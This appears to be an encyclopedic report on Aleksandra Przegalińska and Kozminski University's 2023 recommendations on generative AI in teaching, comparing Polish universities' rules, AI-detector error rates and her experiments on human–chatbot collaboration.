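# Aleksandra Przegalińska and Kozminski University's policy on generative AI in teaching, 2023–2026

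## Przegalińska's role at Kozminski and her views before ChatGPT

Aleksandra Przegalińska, a Polish philosopher who studies artificial intelligence (AI), is a vice-rector of Kozminski University, a private business school in Warsaw. In February 2023, less than three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the university issued recommendations on ChatGPT and similar generative AI programs, which produce text, images, audio or video in response to a written request. The university has since added AI tools, training and courses. Przegalińska has argued publicly about academic integrity, examinations and what students should know about AI, and has published research on how people work with it.

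Przegalińska's opinions and research are separate from Kozminski's policy on generative AI. The university's rules are binding on students, unlike the views she gives in interviews as a vice-rector. Studies of people using chatbots may provide evidence for or against those rules, but her research doesn't necessarily show that the policy works.

### The university

The school's Polish name is Akademia Leona Koźmińskiego. Andrzej Koźmiński, an economist and sociologist, co-founded it and was its first rector, from 1993 to 2011, according to Kozminski University's *University authorities*. Its three colleges teach management, finance and economics, and law. It has 75,000 graduates, according to Kozminski University's *Year Book 2024* (2024), and holds three international accreditations for business education, EQUIS, AACSB and AMBA. The university estimates that only about 1% of the world's roughly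 15,000 business schools and economics faculties have all three. The *Financial Times* ranked it 38th among European business schools in 2024, and it was the only Polish school on the list.

A board of trustees appoints the rector, who heads the university. The rector chooses the vice-rectors, who each have an assigned area, and asks the board and the university senate for an opinion on the team. Grzegorz Mazurek, who works on digital transformation and online marketing, has been rector since September 2020. He stood unopposed for re-election, and the trustees unanimously chose him on 25 March 2024 for a four-year term from 1 September 2024, as Kozminski University (2024) announced.

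Przegalińska therefore holds her office because Mazurek chose her. The two had worked together before he became rector. "In bot we trust", a 2019 paper on measuring chatbot performance, has five authors, including both of them, according to the publication list in Cliffipedia's *Grzegorz Mazurek*, a copy of a Wikipedia article.

### Her offices

An older version of Kozminski University's *University authorities* lists her earlier post as vice-rector for "International Relations and ESR". ESR stands for Ethics and Social Responsibility, according to the bookseller Abbey's author note for *Converging Minds*, one of her later books. It is unclear when she started, but she cannot have taken over international relations before 2020, because Mazurek held that post from 2012 until he became rector. She was in this role when the recommendations on ChatGPT appeared in February 2023.

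Her post changed with the rector's new term. The yearbook lists her on the 2024–2028 team as vice-rector for innovation, with Mariola Ciszewska-Mlinarič, the dean of the College of Management, responsible for international cooperation and ESR. The change most likely took effect on 1 September 2024, the first day of the term.

"AI" appeared in her title about a year later. In July 2025, Kozminski University's *Prof. Aleksandra Przegalińska among the 200 most influential people shaping the future* (2025) still listed her as "Vice-Rector for Innovation". By 21 November she was "Vice-Rector for AI and Innovation", in Kozminski University's *Professor Aleksandra Przegalińska named AI Visionary of the Year* (2025). The wording has varied since. The university's list of authorities still had only "Innovation" in March 2026, while a notice of 2 July 2026, Kozminski University's *Prof. Aleksandra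 Przegalińska receives the title of professor of social sciences* (2026), has "Innovation and AI". This looks more like a longer title for the same office than a second appointment.

She was still vice-rector for innovation and AI on 24 August 2026, according to the news site naTemat in *Połowa Polaków nie nadąża za AI* ("Half of Poles can't keep up with AI"). Mazurek was still rector on 5 November, when he spoke at a forum on business education that Nauka w Polsce covered in *Rektorzy* (2026). The team's term runs to 2028, so she very probably remains in post at the end of 2026.

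The titles of Przegalińska's two offices name an area but don't specify her powers. Teaching has had its own vice-rector throughout. During Mazurek's first term a lawyer was Vice-Rector for Didactic Affairs, and since 2024 Jolanta Tkaczyk, a professor of marketing, has been vice-rector for students and the quality of education. Formally, then, neither of Przegalińska's offices put her in charge of how the university teaches and examines. Her titles don't show how much she influenced its approach to AI, though as its best-known specialist in the subject she may well have had a large influence.

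Her other work at the university is easier to describe:

- She belongs to the Department of Management in Networked and Digital Societies and heads Human Race, a research centre on how people and machines interact. The centre runs conferences, seminars and workshops and keeps up contacts with technology companies.
- With Izabela Grabowska she coordinates EUonAIR, an alliance of European universities that Kozminski leads and that aims to bring AI-based methods into higher education. The project has 14.4 million euros of funding for 48 months from January 2025.
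- She leads a programme on AI in management, according to CLJE's *Aleksandra Przegalinska*, her profile at Harvard Law School's Center for Labor and a Just Economy, where she is a senior research associate.

She also helped to design an English-language bachelor's specialisation in management and AI. The university biography that mentions it appears, from its use of the present tense, to date from autumn 2020, so AI was probably a subject of study at Kozminski well before ChatGPT was released. In 2026 Poland's prime minister appointed her to a new advisory body, the Council for the Future, and the president awarded her the title of professor, Poland's highest academic title.

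### Techno-realism

Przegalińska wrote her doctorate at the University of Warsaw on the philosophy of AI. Her 2016 monograph *Virtual Beings* dealt with how phenomenology, the branch of philosophy that studies first-person experience, has influenced AI. By 2018 she was publishing experiments on how people react to chatbots.

In a 2019 interview with the magazine of the Polish Academy of Sciences, Przegalińska distinguished two meanings of "simulation". The first is a computer simulation of a neural network, which does in virtual space what engineers would find very hard to build physically. She saw no deceit in that. She objected to the second, in which a simple system uses crude tricks to appear to have an ability it lacks. She said this happens often in robotics, and she considered it mere pretence, not AI. The remark shows her looking past a machine's performance to how it is produced,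 as teachers would soon have to do with their students' essays. It would be a stretch, though, to read it as an early verdict on ChatGPT, which is not a simple system.

Her fullest statement from this period is a short book with Dariusz Jemielniak, a colleague at Kozminski with whom she had already written *Collaborative Society* (2020). Cambridge University Press put it online on 21 March 2023, five weeks after the university's recommendations, and in print on 6 April. In it Przegalinska and Jemielniak (2023), in *Strategizing AI in Business and Education*, set out to describe the state of AI while avoiding both a "rose-colored utopia" and "hyper-apocalyptic gloom". (Her publications in English drop the accent from her name.)

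Their chapter titles show a little more of their position. One chapter is on "AI evangelism and snake oil sales", and the next is headed "Techno-realism: red pill, blue pill – you don't have to choose". The works they cite include both extremes, with Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and several news reports of Elon Musk's warnings on one side, and a report of the head of Google calling AI more important than fire or electricity on the other. They also cite pieces on companies that sell ordinary software as AI.

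This middle position is not very specific. Most people who write about AI would place themselves somewhere between utopia and doom, and the interesting disagreements are about where. The more distinctive idea is probably in the ninth chapter, "Collaborative AI", a term Przegalińska and her co-authors use for AI that works as a partner in a person's job without replacing them. The term recurs in her later research.

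Przegalinska and Jemielniak's book has "education" in its title, but its chapter headings name strategy, competitive advantage and marketing, and its summary refers to "strategic management" and "business organizations". Neither the headings nor the summary mentions schools, students or examinations. The cited works closest to education are two on retraining workers and one on a prototype university campus in a virtual world. None of this is a view on student essays or academic integrity, and it would be wrong to treat the book as the theory behind the university's policy.

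The reference list also suggests that the authors wrote most of the book before ChatGPT came out. The latest date in the list is 5 April 2022, when the authors consulted a web page, and the latest news story, about a program that beat eight world champions at bridge, is from a week earlier. ChatGPT came out almost eight months later, and no title in the list mentions it. However, the authors could have revised the text afterwards without adding references.

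The list has several papers on GPT-3, the predecessor to ChatGPT that OpenAI introduced in 2020, including one on whether it could pass for a human writer and another on using it to draft replies to emails. People who followed the field closely could see in 2020 that machines were learning to write fluent prose. In November 2022, ChatGPT made that ability available to anyone with a web browser.

### What ChatGPT changed for universities

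Teachers usually set essays to find out whether students have read the material, understood it and can write. They treat a clear and accurate answer as evidence of all three. That evidence was never perfect, since students could copy or pay someone else to write. But software can find the original of a copied text, and a ghostwriter costs money and has to keep quiet.

Generative AI removes both obstacles. A student can type in the question and hand in the answer, and plagiarism software usually has no original to match because the wording is new. A fluent essay no longer shows that the student can write it, or even understand it. This also hurts honest students, because a good essay is now weaker evidence of their ability.

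The difficulty remains. In *Czy AI oducza nas myśleć?* ("Is AI unteaching us to think?"), a summary of a podcast conversation with Przegalińska, the journalist Joanna Cieśla (2026) wrote that it is hard to be certain that students wrote their papers themselves. She added that, with current technology, a fake recording is easier to expose than a machine-written text.

An obvious response is to check the text with an AI detector, a program that estimates whether a machine wrote it. Researchers were working on such programs before ChatGPT, and Przegalińska and Jemielniak cite a 2021 paper on recognising the output of GPT-3 and two other models. A detector can miss a generated essay or flag one that a student wrote unaided. The second mistake is much worse for the student, because an estimate gives her nothing to rebut, whereas with a charge of plagiarism she can at least compare her text with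 the one she supposedly copied.

Another response is to ask students to disclose their use of generative AI by marking where and how they used it in a piece of work. Robert Olkiewicz, the rector of the University of Wrocław, said when he opened the academic year on 1 October 2026 that using AI is no disgrace, but hiding it is wrong, as Nauka w Polsce reported in *Wrocław/ Rektor UWr* (2026). Under a disclosure rule, the offence is concealing the tool rather than using it. The rule's weakness is that it depends on students' honesty, and a teacher who cannot detect undeclared use cannot enforce it either.

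Universities can also teach AI literacy, which is the ability to use AI tools, check what they produce and judge when not to use them. The last two skills are the hardest for beginners, because checking an answer takes some of the knowledge they came to university to acquire. These skills also matter because graduates will be responsible for the AI output they use, even if they cannot judge it. At the November 2026 forum, Mazurek said that AI offers many possibilities but that people make the decisions and are responsible for them, Nauka w Polsce reported.

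Polish universities' policies on generative AI must comply with Article 76(2) of the Law on Higher Education and Science of 20 July 2018, which requires a diploma thesis to be independent work, produced by the student personally. Parliament passed the law more than four years before ChatGPT was released, when the usual threats to independence were copying and ghostwriting.

The requirement of "independent work" is easy to apply to generative AI only in clear cases. A student meets it if a chatbot only corrects her commas, and fails it if the chatbot writes her thesis. The words alone do not settle whether she may take from it an outline, a summary of the literature or a first draft that she then reworks. Disclosure does not settle this either, because a student who openly marks a whole chapter as ChatGPT's work has been honest with her examiners but still has not written it herself.

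## The 2023 recommendations on ChatGPT

On 14 February 2023 Kozminski University (2023) published its recommendations on ChatGPT and similar generators. They start from the principle that people who use a generator must be honest about it and mark accurately where it served as support. Eight points follow:

1. Lecturers should be open to digital tools, including ChatGPT, and use them in assignments, group projects and classes. The aim is to improve students' critical thinking and to find out where the tools are useful in study and at work.
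2. Students may use the tools in research, as long as they work independently and are open about the technology.
3. Lecturers should make students aware that ChatGPT makes mistakes, gives biased results and sometimes produces offensive material.
4. They should encourage students to use varied sources and data.
5. They should choose examinations that properly test knowledge, skills and social competence, given the harm that ChatGPT could do here. The university gave no examples of suitable forms.
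6. They should promote the use of AI detectors on diploma theses and other written assignments. The same point includes the rule that text from ChatGPT does not count as a student's independent work.
7. The university should introduce random checks of written work with detectors.
8. It should build up a knowledge base on these tools and a platform where people can exchange experience.

Most of the recommendations are advice to lecturers. Students must mark their use of an AI generator, check its answers and not present its text as their own. The university set no penalty for breaking these rules and no procedure for disputed cases.

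### Two English versions and an uncertain date

Kozminski University posted a second English version of the recommendations on 12 June 2023. It has the same eight points in the same order, but the wording differs throughout. The two versions are probably separate translations of one Polish text, not an original and a revision.

The June heading is clearer because it addresses the recommendations to lecturers, while the February heading has no addressee. The point on research begins with "Permission to use" the tools in February and "Using" them in June, but the conditions are the same, so the new wording does not indicate a change of policy. Detectors "guarantee" greater integrity in the February version and "ensure" it in the June version, and both words overstate what detectors can do. The June version also replaces "content developed independently by a student" with "independent student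 work", which is closer to the language of the Polish law on diploma theses.

A 2024 slide deck from SGGW, the Warsaw University of Life Sciences, quotes the Polish text, which, like the June version, addresses lecturers. The deck lists nine sets of Polish recommendations and rules from 2023. Kozminski's is first, dated March, but Kozminski's own page gives 14 February, which is better evidence. The March date may come from a later Polish posting or be a mistake. Kozminski's set is first on the list with either date, because the next entry is from April.

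### Who speaks for the policy

The university quoted its rector, Mazurek, as saying that such tools are here to stay and that the future belongs to people who can use technology responsibly and think critically. It also quoted Przegalińska, then vice-rector for international cooperation, who called the recommendations "extremely important from an ethical point of view" and said they should both help people follow best practice and define boundaries.

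She did not say where the boundaries lie. The university named no author on either page, so her statement is evidence that she supported the policy, not that she wrote it. The two purposes she named describe the list well, since it encourages using ChatGPT in class and also has a rule on independent work. The two purposes are hardest to reconcile in a student's thesis.

### A chapter that ChatGPT drafted

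Students may use ChatGPT if they disclose it, but the text it generates is not their independent work. These rules are compatible, since a marked quotation is also allowed without counting as the student's own writing. The University of Agriculture in Krakow (2025) explicitly connects the two in its rules for staff, who must disclose their use of AI because AI-generated content is not the author's independent work.

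Using ChatGPT's text is no longer comparable to quotation once the student starts to rewrite it. Suppose she outlines a thesis chapter herself, including its argument, order and main sources, and ChatGPT turns the outline into fifteen pages. She then spends two weeks checking the sources, cutting three incorrect paragraphs, changing one conclusion and rephrasing nearly every sentence.

Some of this is easy to judge under the recommendations. She did nothing wrong by using ChatGPT, but she must disclose it when she hands in the chapter, however thoroughly she rewrote the text. The fifteen pages were clearly not her independent work before she rewrote them.

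It is unclear whether the final chapter counts as independent work, because the university did not define when edited text stops counting as generated. One lecturer could accept it because the argument and most of the wording are now the student's. Another could object that a thesis should test, among other things, whether a student can turn an outline into a chapter, and that she edited a draft she should have written herself. Both positions are compatible with the recommendations. The two lecturers disagree about the chapter's purpose, so a lecturer to whom this matters would have to explain that purpose before the student starts.

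A student who wrote a chapter with ChatGPT's help has to show where it helped, but after two weeks of rewriting she can't point to a specific passage. Footnoting every paragraph would be absurd, but one sentence in the introduction could hide how much came from ChatGPT. The university did not specify a form of disclosure, whether a lecturer may ban the tool altogether, or whether openly marked use should affect the grade.

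### How other Polish universities handle the same chapter

This vagueness was normal. In November 2024, only 17 of 57 Polish universities, most of them from the top of a national ranking, had published rules or guidance on AI. Two kept theirs behind a login. The other 15, including Kozminski, allowed some use of AI, and most of their documents were very general. They typically left decisions to the lecturer and required students to report what they had used. Most were unclear about generated text, which they neither included in their examples of permitted uses nor forbade.

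SGH Warsaw School of Economics was the exception. Its rector introduced principles for written assignments on 5 February 2024 through *Information Regulation No. 5*. The school's *Excerpt from the principles of using AI* allows students to use AI to brainstorm, search the literature, proofread and write code. They may not use it to generate paragraphs or chapters, even as a first draft, or to expand their own text.

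Under *Zarządzenie nr 426/2023/2024*, an order of 20 March 2024, supervisors at Adam Mickiewicz University in Poznań decide, in agreement with the student, whether and how the student may use AI in a thesis. The student must mark every fragment made with AI, in particular by giving the prompts (the instructions the student typed) or the output.

| | Kozminski University | SGH Warsaw School of Economics | Adam Mickiewicz University |
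|---|---|---|---|
| May ChatGPT draft the chapter? | No clear answer | No | Only if the supervisor allows it |
| What must the student disclose? | Where a generator served as support | How and how far she used AI, in a separate section | Every fragment made with AI, in particular by giving prompts or output |

At SGH, the chapter breaks the rules if ChatGPT wrote the first draft, even if the student discloses it. This is the clearest of the three answers, but it is hard to enforce because an examiner will find little evidence if the student has rewritten every sentence.

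At Adam Mickiewicz University, the student would have to ask her supervisor before using ChatGPT to draft a chapter. The university's *Guidelines for the thesis preparation using generative AI* gives examples of permitted use, such as proofreading a text that the student wrote herself. Drafting a chapter is not among them, but the list is open-ended. The guidelines tell reviewers not to lower the grade for use that the supervisor approved and the student marked properly, but to look closely at whether the analysis is hers. If her supervisor agreed, she could put ChatGPT's draft in an appendix. Reviewers could then compare it with her version and see what she rewrote, which they couldn't do if she only stated that she had used ChatGPT. However, an appendix means more reading for everyone, and a student can leave out prompts that embarrass her.

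Even these rules do not fully settle what independence means. Adam Mickiewicz University requires thesis students to declare that they did not use AI, without the supervisor's prior agreement, in a way that violates the independence of academic work. Read literally, this suggests that a supervisor could agree to a violation. The drafters surely meant that use within agreed limits does not violate independence, but then the meaning of independence depends on what those limits are.

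### What a detector's flag is worth

Kozminski turned to detectors to find students who ignore the disclosure rule. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 theses, 100 contain undisclosed AI text. If a detector catches 80% of these and wrongly flags only 2% of the other 900, it would flag 80 theses correctly and 18 wrongly. About 18% of the accused students would have done nothing wrong.

If only 50 theses contain undisclosed AI text, the same detector flags 40 correctly and 19 wrongly, and the share of flags that are wrong rises to 32%. In general, if a share *p* of theses contains such text, and the detector flags a share *s* of these and a share *f* of the rest, the share of flags that are correct is *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). With the same detector, this share falls as fewer students submit undisclosed AI text.

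The random checks that Kozminski recommended do not make a detector's flags more reliable. Checking one thesis in ten, rather than all of them, reduces false and correct accusations by the same proportion. Flags are more reliable when lecturers check only theses they already have reason to doubt. If half of 100 such theses contained undisclosed AI text, the same detector would flag 40 correctly and 1 wrongly. Random checks are still fairer in the sense that every student faces the same risk, and they may deter cheating.

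### Measured error rates

Garland (2026) reports in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* that researchers tested 14 AI detectors in 2023 and none reached 80% accuracy. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) describes another 2023 test, in which seven detectors wrongly flagged as AI-generated an average of 61.3% of 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for an English examination. That error rate would have been alarming for a Polish university with courses in English, though it may not hold for current detectors.

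The best commercial detectors have since improved greatly. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, compared four detectors on 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and on AI-written counterparts. The best, Pangram, wrongly flagged less than 1% of human passages in every genre and missed at most 2% of the AI text. An open-source detector wrongly flagged 31% to 78% of human passages, depending on the genre. A lecturer following the advice to use detectors could pick either, since Kozminski recommended no particular program.

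The research group Epoch AI tested three commercial AI detectors in the versions available in June 2026. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 495 human-written passages, and Originality.ai flagged 4%. All three caught almost everything that AI models wrote from a simple prompt. They missed 10–18% of passages in which a model imitated a particular author's style, and 24–29% of the imitations of scientific writing, the genre in the test closest to a thesis.

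The evidence closest to student work comes from applications to an American master's programme. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran detectors on essays that applicants had submitted before they could have used ChatGPT. GPTZero wrongly flagged at least one essay from 0.8% of applicants, and Pangram from 0.3%. The researchers found no sign that international applicants fared worse. At these rates, about 7 of the 900 honest students would be falsely accused with GPTZero and about 3 with Pangram, compared with 18 at the hypothetical 2% rate.

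Garland argues that better engineering cannot remove the problem, because a university does not know how each student normally writes and some students write much as AI does. Garland measures how far apart two sources of text are by their total variation distance, which ranges from 0 to 1. If a share π of students write within a distance δ of AI text, then a detector that catches a share β of AI text will wrongly flag, on average, at least π(β − δ) of honest work. With π at 10%, δ at 0.05 and β at 80%, the minimum is 7.5%, or 750 false accusations among 10,000 honest students.

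The inequality is correct, but Garland acknowledges that the 10% is only an illustration. Based on the newer measurements, the figure is probably much smaller. If a detector catches 80% of AI text and wrongly flags 0.8% of honest writers, no more than about 1% of those writers can be that close to AI. Students in that group would still risk being wrongly flagged.

All these measurements are for English, and theses at Kozminski may be in Polish. Macko and Kopal (2025), in *CEAID*, tested detectors on news and social media posts in seven Central European languages, including Polish. With 5% of human texts wrongly flagged, a model they had trained for the task caught about 89% of AI texts, while ready-made detectors caught about 14–16%. They did not test the leading commercial programs, so the result is mainly a reason not to assume that the English figures apply to other languages. Polish universities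 have had a free AI check in their national anti-plagiarism system since February 2024, according to Polish Science's *JSA to check if the thesis was written by artificial intelligence* (2024).

### Mixed texts and the case for keeping detectors

The calculation assumed that every thesis contains either undisclosed AI text or no AI text. Kozminski allows disclosed use, and a detector cannot show whether a student has disclosed it. For *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues had an AI model rewrite the abstracts of published papers to improve the prose. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the originals from 2013–2015, but they flagged 38–80% of the rewritten versions, depending on the detector and the period. The detectors were right in the sense that AI had produced the new wording, but the ideas were still the authors', and some universities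 allow this kind of help.

They then ran the AI-written versions through a "humanizer", a program that disguises AI text, and the detectors missed more than 96% of them. If all 100 students in the hypothetical example did the same, a detector would catch fewer than 4 of them and still accuse as many honest ones as before. Jabarian and Imas, however, found that Pangram performed well against a different humanizer. Detectors and humanizers both change quickly, so neither result is likely to last.

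There is a good case for keeping detectors, because teachers will suspect students with or without them. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to judge essays, half of which GPTZero had classed as AI-written. About a third of the ratings that pointed to AI were for essays GPTZero had classed as human-written. The officers also gave lower marks to essays they suspected. A lecturer who relies on her own judgment may therefore treat a larger number of honest students unfairly than a good detector would, and leave them no record to challenge.

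*Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) argues for training and responsible use over outright bans, with the institution, rather than each instructor, setting the rules. Jabarian and Imas propose that an institution decide what rate of false accusations it can tolerate, then adjust the detector to stay below it. With a limit of 0.5%, the detector would flag at most 4 or 5 of the 900 honest students. In their tests, only Pangram met that limit and still caught AI text reliably.

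Kozminski's recommendations have no such limit, and no step between a flag and an accusation. Some other Polish universities were more careful. Adam Mickiewicz University's guidelines, *Wytyczne UAM w sprawie stosowania systemów generujących treści*, which predate its 2024 order, advise teachers to ask the student for an explanation, use several detectors and allow for mistakes. The Poznań University of Economics and Business included random checks in its 2023 recommendations. Its 2025 *Rekomendacje dotyczące wykorzystania generatywnej sztucznej inteligencji w procesie dydaktycznym* still allow detectors but warn that these may not be fully reliable.

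Karr and colleagues would have examiners look at drafts, revision histories and the author's own explanation as well. These would be far more useful than a detector's score in the case of the student with the rewritten chapter, because an examiner could compare her outline, ChatGPT's fifteen pages and her final version to see how much of the work she did.

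## Her research on how people use generative AI, 2023–2026

Przegalińska's experiments since 2023 mostly test how well people do a work task with a chatbot. Many participants in the earliest one were business students, but they were doing a marketer's job. None of her studies appears to measure what students learn with generative AI or how it affects their coursework, so the results are only indirectly relevant to Kozminski's policy, mainly to its advice to use ChatGPT in assignments and group projects.

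### The idea of collaborative AI

Przegalińska was studying AI as a partner in people's work before ChatGPT came out. In *Cobots in knowledge work*, Sowa, Przegalinska and Ciechanowski (2021) distinguished several degrees of closeness between people and AI in managerial work. They expected collaboration to raise productivity and asked 366 people about their preferences.

She then led a project to test the idea, with a grant from Poland's National Science Centre. The plan included interviews, an experiment on marketing campaigns, and a laboratory repeat of that experiment with sensors to record participants' emotions.

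To put their idea of collaborative AI into practice in the marketing experiment, the researchers built a chatbot on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from the time of the first ChatGPT. They set it up to give shorter answers and ask users questions. If a user wanted an advertisement, for example, such a chatbot might first ask who the customers were.

### The chewing gum experiment

Przegalinska, Triantoro and colleagues published the experiment in 2025 as *Collaborative AI in the workplace*. An anonymous manuscript, *Exploring Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), is almost certainly an earlier version, since it applies the same two management theories to the same subject. The researchers may have revised the manuscript's figures before publication.

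The 94 participants came from a large business school in Poland, most likely Kozminski, where four of the authors work. Most were studying for a master's degree, an executive MBA or a postgraduate qualification. Because 83% had jobs, many in senior management, they were not typical students.

Each participant played a marketer whose client was launching a new chewing gum. They had 45 minutes to name it, analyse its competitors, describe a typical customer (a "persona") and write an advertisement. The researchers randomly assigned 43 people to use the chatbot and the other 51 to work alone. Three marketing experts rated the results from 1 to 5.

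| Task | Average with chatbot | Average without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitor analysis | 3.33 | 2.06 | 1.27 |
| Advertisement | 3.17 | 2.05 | 1.12 |
| Persona | 3.10 | 2.09 | 1.01 |
| Product name | 3.51 | 2.80 | 0.71 |
| All four | 3.27 | 2.25 | 1.02 |

The overall difference is very large, at about 1.5 times the typical spread of scores within a group (a measure called Cohen's d). If the scores followed a bell curve, about nine in ten people with the chatbot did better than the average person without it.

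Because people were assigned at random, the chatbot is the most likely cause of the gap between the groups. The judges agreed only moderately, averaging 0.464 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This makes any one person's score unreliable, but it is unlikely to explain a gap this wide.

Nobody in the experiment used an ordinary chatbot for comparison, so the results don't show that the chatbot's collaborative design helped. A program that wrote the whole campaign at once might have scored just as well.

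The authors also concluded that firms gain from training their staff in AI. They based this on the finding that participants who had already used generative AI a lot did better than complete beginners on every task except the product name. In the competitor analysis, for example, the experienced users averaged 3.31 and the beginners 1.99. This is much weaker evidence, because the researchers could not assign past experience at random, and the experienced users may have been better at marketing. The comparison also mixes people who had the chatbot with people who didn't.

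The abstract also includes the claim of "humans outperforming AI" in creative tasks, but the experiment could not test this because no campaign was made by AI alone. The chatbot also improved the product names, though less than it improved results on the other tasks.

GPT-3.5 is long out of date. Current models write far better, so the chatbot's advantage on these tasks would probably be larger today.

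### Personality and chance findings

Kovbasiuk, Triantoro and colleagues, including Przegalińska, asked in *The personality profile of early generative AI adopters* (2025) whether personality affects how well people work with a chatbot. They collected the data in early 2023 from 62 people, 29 of whom had a chatbot. The four tasks match those in the chewing gum experiment, and the judges' agreement is 0.464 in both. The 62 people are therefore probably among the 94 in that experiment, and the two papers should not count as independent evidence.

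The researchers measured the "big five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. On the persona task, the least agreeable participants gained most from the chatbot. In the researchers' statistical model, their estimated score was 3.91 with it and 1.67 without. The most agreeable participants had no measurable gain. On the product-naming task, highly conscientious people gained (3.98 against 2.47) and the least conscientious did not. Among agreeable people, those who had worked with the chatbot were also keener to use such technology in future than those who had not.

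These patterns may well be due to chance. Five traits and five outcomes (the four tasks and the intention to use the technology) make 25 combinations in which a trait could change the chatbot's effect. At the usual statistical threshold, about one test in 20 gives a false positive when there is no real effect, so one or two of the 25 would look significant even if personality made no difference. The researchers found three. The strongest has a *p*-value of 0.0089, meaning that a result at least that strong would occur by chance about once in 112 tests. The simplest correction for running 25 tests lowers the threshold to 0.002, and none of the three meets it.

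Kovbasiuk and colleagues describe the study as a pilot with a small sample. More neurotic participants did better on most tasks, but the researchers warn that this could be a coincidence, because the group with the chatbot happened to be more neurotic.

"Early adopters" in the title is slightly misleading. The researchers decided who used the chatbot, so the phrase describes when the experiment took place better than who took part. It doesn't describe students in 2026, most of whom use AI routinely.

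Newer studies of personality are larger or more focused on education. In *Personality Pairing Improves Human-AI Collaboration*, Ju and Aral (2025) randomly paired 1,258 people with AI agents that had different simulated personalities. The pairs made 7,266 advertisements, and the researchers concluded that suitable pairings improve the work. In *Personality traits predict students' use of generative AI in higher education*, Dolan (2025) reports on a study suggesting that curious, organised and outgoing students are more likely to use AI for learning. Kovbasiuk and colleagues found no effect of openness or extraversion, but they measured the quality of work and the intention to use AI, not actual use in a course.

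### When the chatbot is too close a partner

Przegalińska later found that working closely with AI can do harm. Kozminski University's *When working closely with AI backfires* describes a study in which she and three co-authors asked 221 employees in Germany and the Netherlands to develop a business idea with a chatbot built on GPT-4o, a newer OpenAI model. With a randomly chosen group, the chatbot acted as an equal partner, starting the conversation and offering ideas unprompted, while with the others it waited for questions and deferred to the person.

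Participants then chose the best idea from their session and wrote a plan to carry it out. Independent raters scored the choices 2.76 out of 5 on average after close collaboration and 3.24 after more distant collaboration. The gap nearly disappeared when the ideas were highly original.

The researchers attribute this to constant exchange with an active partner, which they say breaks up the concentration people need to judge ideas. This is plausible, but the quality of the chosen idea also depends on the options. If close collaboration produced weaker ideas, people could judge them equally well and still choose a worse one.

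The plans were also worse after close collaboration, mainly among people who used little of the chatbot's output. Those who used a lot of it wrote better plans, however closely they had worked with the chatbot. The researchers recommend training people to use AI output deliberately. However, they measured reliance by how much of the chatbot's language appeared in the plan, which doesn't distinguish careful selection from copying. Participants also chose how much of the output to use. The result may only mean that GPT-4o wrote better plans than the participants did.

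Other research supports keeping people in charge of some stages. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, a field experiment with professionals, AI mainly improved the ideas people came up with, and human judgement was still valuable for choosing among them.

Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2025) came closer to testing the collaborative design, in an experiment with 486 people. When the AI rewrote people's ideas on its own, the ideas improved substantially but became more alike, and people felt less that the ideas were theirs. When it asked questions or made suggestions instead, quality also rose, without these drawbacks. This is stronger evidence for using a chatbot that asks questions than the chewing gum experiment, which compared such a chatbot only with no AI.

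### A chatbot as supervisor

Przegalińska's group used another marketing task to study a chatbot's manner. Kozminski University's *Does your AI have a personality problem?* describes an experiment in which the chatbot played the participants' supervisor. It was supportive to some participants, while with others it was sarcastic and impatient, took credit for their work and blamed them for problems. The research appeared in *Harvard Business Review* in 2026.

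People who used the hostile chatbot argued with it more and tried to get round its limits. Independent experts rated their work lower. Przegalińska and her co-author Tamilla Triantoro also recorded sweating and small facial muscle movements, according to Quinnipiac University's *Professor explores the hidden psychological effects of AI personas in research study* (2026). These readings showed more stress with the hostile chatbot, although the two groups answered satisfaction surveys similarly.

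Neither university gives the number of participants, the AI model or the size of the differences, so it is hard to tell how much the chatbot's manner mattered. Few universities would give students an abusive chatbot, so the gap between the surveys and the other measures is more relevant to them. A university that only asks students whether they like an AI tool could miss problems with it.

The authors also warn that an overly agreeable AI can confirm poor ideas and weaken critical thinking. That may be the more realistic danger for students, but an experiment that compares a supportive chatbot with a hostile one doesn't test it.

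### Better work is not the same as learning

In all these experiments, experts judged work that people had done with the chatbot's help. The researchers did not test people again without the chatbot, so they did not measure learning.

The chewing gum experiment does not show whether a student who uses a chatbot learns more, less or the same amount as one who works alone. Suppose one student writes a competitor analysis alone and scores 2, and another writes hers with a chatbot and scores 3.3. A week later, both write a new one without help. If both score 2, the chatbot improved the second student's first analysis, but she learned nothing extra from using it. If she scores 1.5 and the other student scores 2.5, she may have learned less because the chatbot did the part she needed to practise.

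Elshall et al. (2025) measured both kinds of outcome in a university course. A class that used GPT-4o did better on realistic tasks than a class that used the older GPT-3.5, but their examination results did not differ. The researchers did not assign students to the two classes at random, so the classes may have differed in other ways. Both classes used AI, so the study can't show whether students would have learned more without it.

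Joanna Mytnik, who heads the Center for Modern Education at the Gdańsk University of Technology, is more pessimistic. She told Science in Poland that language models can harm the development of knowledge and skills in people who know little about a field. If she is right, Przegalińska's results are a poor guide to how AI affects first-year students, because many of the participants were experienced managers who could tell when a chatbot's marketing advice was bad.

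### What Polish students do with AI

Recent figures on Polish students come from other researchers. For *Studenci UW w trakcie rewolucji AI 2026* ("University of Warsaw students during the AI revolution"), Jaubin and Zulczyk (2026) surveyed 223 students in March 2026. About 62% had used AI tools at least several times a week over the previous month, including 22% who used them daily. Only 9% had not used them at all.

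For university work, 61% used AI to summarise texts, 57% to explain difficult concepts and 54% to improve their style. For inspiration or to structure their assignments, 37% used it, which is closer to the point where people dispute whether the work is still independent. About 12% did not use it for their studies. The survey did not include having AI write a whole assignment as an answer option, so it cannot be used to estimate how common that is.

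The sample was not random, and students reported their own habits. Jaubin and Zulczyk also cite a 2026 survey by Britain's Higher Education Policy Institute in which 95% of students said they used AI in their studies. The exact share at the University of Warsaw is uncertain, but AI users are very unlikely to be a minority there.

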